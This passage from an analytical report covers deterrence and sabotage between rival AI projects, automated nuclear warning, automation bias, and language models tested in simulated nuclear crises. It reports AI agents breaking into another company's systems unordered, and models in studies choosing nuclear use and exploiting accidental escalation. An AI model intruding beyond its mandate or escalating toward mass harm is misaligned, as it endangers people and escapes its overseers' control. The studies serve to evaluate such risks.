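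A state that wants to stop a private project could threaten the company, its government or both. The company can pause a training run immediately, and it may be easier to frighten, as Russia may have found when its ambassador warned Elon Musk about Crimea. But if one company pauses, its competitors can continue. The government can restrain all of them, at least in principle, but it may not want to. MIRI suggests that a government might let companies continue because it fears that any interference would make the country lose the race.

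Even a willing government may have trouble promising restraint on a company's behalf. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to disable two models, but customers can see when a released model disappears. An experiment inside a laboratory is much harder to police, and officials may not understand what the company has achieved. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to judge technical claims made by an American company seeking government support and others implied by a Chinese project's timeline. If a government cannot judge its own companies' claims, it can give a rival little assurance about those companies.

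Delaney treats the United States as a single actor for simplicity, and expects Washington to take more control of American projects if China begins sabotaging them. This is plausible, but the government could then bargain only after the attacks had started.

### Who may order the sabotage

A state that threatens sabotage also needs clear control of its own agencies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rival projects or prepare attacks on them, because this is already part of their job. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder are therefore easy to reach, but a rival may mistake an agency's routine operation for a warning from the head of government.

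Some methods would be hard to call off. Delaney mentions the possibility of secretly hiring criminals to cut cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. A leader who promised to stop the attacks once the rival complied might be unable to reach everyone involved. Putting one authority in charge of every step of escalation would make that promise more believable, but it might slow the response when the rival's project was weeks from completion.

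AI agents also make it harder to tell whether a state ordered an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had ordered them to attack another company. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government could reasonably have suspected the first step of an American sabotage campaign.

### One national project or several companies

A government could solve part of the bargaining problem by taking over its country's frontier AI work. One office could then order a halt, admit inspectors and answer for any breach. But rivals might see the takeover as a bid for dominance, especially if the new project were secret and run by the military.

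Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping any one project, and that each project has a 10 per cent chance of crossing the red line despite the government's promise.

| | One national project | Five separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that sabotage stops every project | 80% | 33% |
| Chance that at least one project crosses the line | 10% | 41% |

Several separate companies are harder to destroy or restrain than a single project, but the difference is smaller than it would be if they were fully independent, because they may buy chips from the same factory and one government order may restrain them all. Dispersal also makes spying harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, many spread over several sites.

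*America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* warns that building a national project with existing supply chains could place Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. Delaney adds that China might only need to claim that it had tampered with a model. If the Pentagon could not disprove the claim, it might not trust the model with military work.

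An international project would spread control among governments. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation control computing resources, while every member state also holds significant capabilities of its own to deter violations. This could reassure members that nobody would seize the project. But if each of five members could disable the project alone, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 23 per cent.

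### A superior system before and after it is finished

A state with verified, unified control of a far superior AI system may seem able to make ideal threats, because its rivals would know that the system works and follows orders, and that nobody else can use it.

That is only partly right, even once the system is finished. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state defeat any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no harm to itself. A state with a decisive advantage might still lose several cities if a few dozen enemy warheads survived, so its threats over small matters would remain doubtful, as nuclear threats are today. CNAS also cautions that AGI would not automatically give a state power, because the state would have to find uses for it that worked and were worth their cost.

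With an overwhelming advantage, p could come close to 1. But the owner would no longer need to spare anyone, and its earlier promises would be hard to enforce. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard. The owner's restraint would then become believable because the owner would no longer have sole control over what the AI did, though rivals would still have to verify the training.

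The greater difficulty comes before the system is finished. Suppose a rival's present position is worth 50, and would be worth 10 if the project gave its owner dominance. Sabotage has an even chance of success, and attempting it would reduce the value of the rival's position by 15, including the expected retaliation. Since an attempt would halve the rival's expected loss from the project, the rival attacks if half of that loss is greater than 15.

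| What the rival believes | Chance of dominance | Rival's position under dominance | Expected loss | Gain from sabotage before its cost | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner may not manage to build or control the system | 0.50 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Waits |
| Verification shows that the owner has firm control | 0.90 | 10 | 36 | 18 | Attacks |
| As above, and the owner will share the benefits | 0.90 | 35 | 13.5 | 6.75 | Waits |

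In the second row, proof of control provokes the attack, because a rival has more reason to stop a system from being finished if it would support stronger threats. In the third row, the owner avoids the attack by making a believable promise about what it will do once the system is finished, which is the hardest promise to make.

Verification would be less harmful if the rival also feared a runaway system. Suppose that in the first row it sees a further 40 per cent chance that the owner will build the system and lose control, and expects that to be as bad as domination. Its expected loss is then already 36, so it attacks even without proof that the owner can control the system. Such proof would not dissuade it either, unless the owner also promised to share.

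Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that finishes first may be able to block any attack on its project. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry, and the slower side has a reason to strike while it can. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep pace in development and make their data centres harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

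These proposals contradict MAIM on whether to protect data centres. Mazarr compares protection to the secure nuclear forces that made a first strike pointless in the Cold War. But a protected AI project keeps improving, whereas a missile submarine can hide for years without making its owner any stronger. Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, giving rivals time to adapt. If he is right, protecting data centres removes an easy target and calms both sides. If a recursion could instead turn a small lead into dominance within months, a rival that saw the defences being built might decide to attack before they were finished.

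## False alarms, speed and automation on both sides

The argument over protecting data centres is about whether a measure would calm a rivalry, not whether it would make a threat believable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes strategic stability as a condition in which war starts only if somebody deliberately chooses it. That requires crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first, and a low risk of an accidental attack.

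A measure can improve one of these and harm another. One example is launching on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This makes retaliation more likely and leaves fewer missiles for an attacker to destroy, but gives leaders only minutes to discover that a warning is false.

| Measure | Credibility of retaliation | Crisis stability | Risk of accident |
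|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines that an enemy cannot find | Higher | Better | Little change |
| Missiles that can destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos | Higher | Worse, because each side may want to fire first | Higher if the enemy starts launching on warning |
| Launching on warning | Higher | Mixed | Higher |
| Locks that need a code from the capital | Lower if an attack could cut off the capital | Worse if decapitation looks likely to succeed | Lower |

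After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. According to Horowitz and colleagues, each could reportedly restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds, so neither lost any credibility. But the change gave little protection against the accident people most feared, because a Russian missile launched by accident, without a flight plan, would reportedly revert to its American target automatically.

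### How a small yearly risk adds up

The British citizens in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey estimated the risk of an accident in a single crisis, but governments keep nuclear systems for decades. Suppose an automated launch system has a 1 per cent chance of a false trigger each year. The chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

If a rival has a system with the same failure rate, and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one of them has a false trigger is

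1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45.

These figures are illustrative because nobody outside a real programme knows its failure rate, and those inside may not know it either. The figures also depend heavily on how a state uses the system.

| Assumption | One system over 30 years | Two independent systems over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always on, 1% a year | 26% | 45% |
| Always on, but a person stops nine in ten false triggers | 3% | 6% |
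| On for two weeks a year | 1% | 2% |
| On for two weeks a year, when false triggers are ten times as likely | 11% | 21% |

The last two rows apply to a system like Perimeter, which Soviet leaders meant to activate only in a crisis. If false triggers are equally likely at all times, keeping the system off for 50 weeks a year cuts the risk by a factor of 26. But a crisis brings more aircraft, missile movements and jamming for sensors to misread. If false triggers were 26 times as likely in those two weeks, the risk would be the same as that of running the system all year at the ordinary rate.

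The two systems may not be independent either. If a false launch by one would set off the other, the chance of at least one false trigger is still 45 per cent, but any false trigger could now lead to a full nuclear exchange.

### Two automated systems that respond to each other

Software can make a crisis worse even if it cannot launch anything. Suppose states A and B let software set their alert levels, from 1 (peacetime) to 5 (weapons ready to fire). Each program is set to keep its own side one level above the other, up to the maximum, and takes 30 seconds to detect a change and respond. Each state's staff need five minutes to get the leader on the phone.

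| Time | Event | A's level | B's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A's sensors mistake a weather rocket for a missile | 2 | 1 |
| 0:30 | B's software responds to A's alert | 2 | 3 |
| 1:00 | A's software responds to B's | 4 | 3 |
| 1:30 | B's software responds again | 4 | 5 |
| 2:00 | A's software reaches the maximum | 5 | 5 |
| 5:00 | Both leaders join their first call | 5 | 5 |

Each leader learns that the adversary's weapons are ready to fire. B's leader cannot know that a weather rocket started the escalation, and A's staff may not have realised it yet. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, which a state does not intend at all, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose without realising that it is crossing an adversary's line. The first step is accidental, and the later ones are closer to inadvertent, because each government chose its rule without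 foreseeing how the two rules would interact.

Not every pair of systems would behave like this. Suppose each side matches 80 per cent of any increase it sees in the other's readiness. An initial rise of 10 then leads to rises of 8, 6.4 and 5.1, and the responses die out. At 120 per cent, the rises are 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and they keep growing. If A responds at 150 per cent and B at only 50 per cent, each full round multiplies the rise by 0.75, so the responses still die out. One cautious side can therefore stop the spiral if it accepts being less ready than its rival for a while.

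Something similar happened on American stock markets on 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped to drive the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent at its lowest, and prices recovered most of the loss within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. Rival militaries have no common operator, like an exchange, that can pause them both, so they would have to build in their own delays. With a ten-minute wait before each increase, both leaders would have been on the phone before B's first response. Horowitz also proposes an agreement on autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which militaries would share information about their deployments.

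### Horowitz's argument about speed

A state that expects to lose a war quickly will be reluctant to accept such delays. The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined this problem in *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article on autonomous weapons. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces a talk on the same subject, explains that he concentrates on two features of these weapons: they may operate faster, and humans may have less control over what they do in battle. His later article spells out how their speed could affect nuclear weapons:

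1. Militaries adopt AI so that they can act before an opponent has time to decide.
2. Their opponents fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.
3. To avoid this, they consider launching on warning or giving commanders authority in advance.
4. Both policies leave less opportunity to catch a mistake.

The danger can thus come from weapons unconnected to nuclear forces. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that Horowitz saw "some risk" in automating early warning but a potentially "large risk" in how autonomy in conventional weapons affects crisis stability, because fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

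A made-up example shows how speed could also give a state a reason to strike first. Peace is worth 50 to each side, victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0, and fighting subtracts 30 from each side's total whoever wins. With slow forces, whichever side attacks first has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 25 on average and being attacked is worth 15, so a state should attack only if it thinks there is at least a 71 per cent chance that the other side is about to. With fast forces, the side that attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is now worth 45 and being attacked is worth −5, so the threshold drops to 9 per cent. Each side also knows that the other has reached the same conclusion, so it can easily justify a 9 per cent suspicion.

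Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt this argument: nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, including when they have little time to decide. A fleet would still need days to cross an ocean even if software could choose a target in a second. The argument is more worrying where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could unintentionally damage the nuclear forces.

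### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five American missile launches and gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the early-warning centre, put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. He had a "funny feeling" in his gut and correctly reported a malfunction.

Petrov used knowledge that the satellites lacked. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm from the satellites was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never missed a real attack, an alarm would mean only about a 1 per cent chance of one. Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. If 1 in 100 real attacks and half of all false alarms would look that small, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. A programmer could have written a rule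 about the number of missiles, but only by thinking of it beforehand.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes, though some fighter aircraft had already taken off. Their judgment relied on comparing independent sources, which a well-designed program could also do.

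Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack.

It is also hard to draw lessons from wars that did not happen. If a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a similar survivorship bias in claims that the taboo on nuclear weapons is strong. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 45 per cent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, it would be 92 per cent. Since 80 years without nuclear war is only about twice as likely under the lower figure, that record is weak evidence about which figure is correct.

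The choice of stories creates another bias, because an officer who overrules a faulty computer gets far more attention than a computer that correctly discards a false signal. People have also been wrong to ignore a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

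### People who take advice from machines

Unlike Petrov, other operators have given in to automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews had the final say over firing, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", according to Horowitz and colleagues.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied such errors in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge relied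 on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among the best informed.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were of similar age and had also attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
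| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for trials in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the public made little distinction between the two. The last row probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. Its number of trials suggests that it includes every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and people had no reason to change it.

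Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but their design cannot prove it. The cadets were surveyed three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. They were also better at the task to begin with, although the statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The experiment put no lives at stake and could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. Cadets who can spot a wrong label on an aircraft might still accept a false missile warning.

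Making an automated system more reliable may also make its supervisors less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a warning system gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks and officers catch 90 per cent of them, one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm that nobody catches. If engineers cut false alarms to 1 in 5,000 checks, but officers grow complacent and catch only half, the rate of uncaught false alarms stays the same.

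### Language models in simulated crises

Language models may soon give advice of this kind in a crisis, if they don't already. Three studies from 2026 tested how they behave in simulated crises. Payne had models lead rival nuclear states. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave them multiple-choice scenarios written by experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked them to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate.

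| Test | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 crisis games | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games |
| 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B | In escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers |
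| One move against a defenceless opponent | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro 3.1 and Flash 3, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude models and Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese; most others launched nearly every time in any language |

In Payne's games, both players chose their moves at the same time, after announcing intentions that they were free to ignore. The software also gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming up to three steps more severe, and only the player who made the move was told that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed a lesser choice to the maximum. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The players also tried to exploit accidents, for example by treating an unintended escalation as useful because it might make them look reckless.

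GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when games had a deadline. It was usually restrained in open-ended games against other models and lost all four, but with a deadline it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was. No model made a concession in any game, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. Payne suggests that credible threats sped up escalation, but two copies of GPT-5.2 that found each other highly credible played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

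The game's rules explain some of this aggression. The player that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. This gave a model trying to win an incentive to escalate. A real government would not have the same incentive because it could lose cities. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

The answers were also unstable. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of the same escalation question produced the same choice only 43 per cent of the time, though the researchers also shuffled the order of the options. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet was already winning and had no need to launch, but it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Telling it to reason in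 English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. Because the answers depend so much on the wording, none of these percentages can be used to estimate the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

Simulations like these can reveal that a model is inconsistent or behaves differently under a deadline before anyone relies on it, but they cannot show how a president would treat its advice. Neither Payne nor Touchent asked a model to decide whether a warning was real, as Petrov had to.

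### How AI could make warning safer

AI might do part of Petrov's job well. Horowitz and the former White House official Pranay Vaddi both believe faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation could reduce false alarms by sorting large amounts of data, and could reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack. More reliable communications would also help, since a leader who expects later orders to get through has less need to launch early.

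These benefits depend on how a state uses the technology. Suppose engineers can set a warning filter in two ways. One setting passes on ten false warnings a decade and misses 1 per cent of real attacks, while the other passes on one false warning and misses 10 per cent. A country with well-hidden submarines can choose the second, because it could still retaliate after an attack it missed. A country that expects to lose most of its missiles on the ground may choose the first. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, the reverse of American priorities. A better filter would improve both settings, but an insecure state might use the improvement to detect attacks sooner and launch faster.

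Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as they should. Too much trust could lead an officer to accept a false alarm, and too little could lead the officer to ignore a system that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

How a system presents information also matters. The Soviet satellites had detected what looked like a flash, but Petrov's screen reported a missile strike. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reporting only the flash would have been less likely to mislead him, though it would have left him more to interpret. The data must also be unbiased. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to judge whether the United States was close to decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched their leaders' fears,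 and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. A modern model could make the same mistake with far more data.

Better surveillance that reassures one state may also help it find the other's mobile missiles and submarines. If the other state fears losing them, it has more reason to fire first. Horowitz doubts that AI alone will make a disarming strike practical. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 50 is about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, the chance of finding them all rises to about 61 per cent, but the attacker would still have to hit every launcher before it moved.
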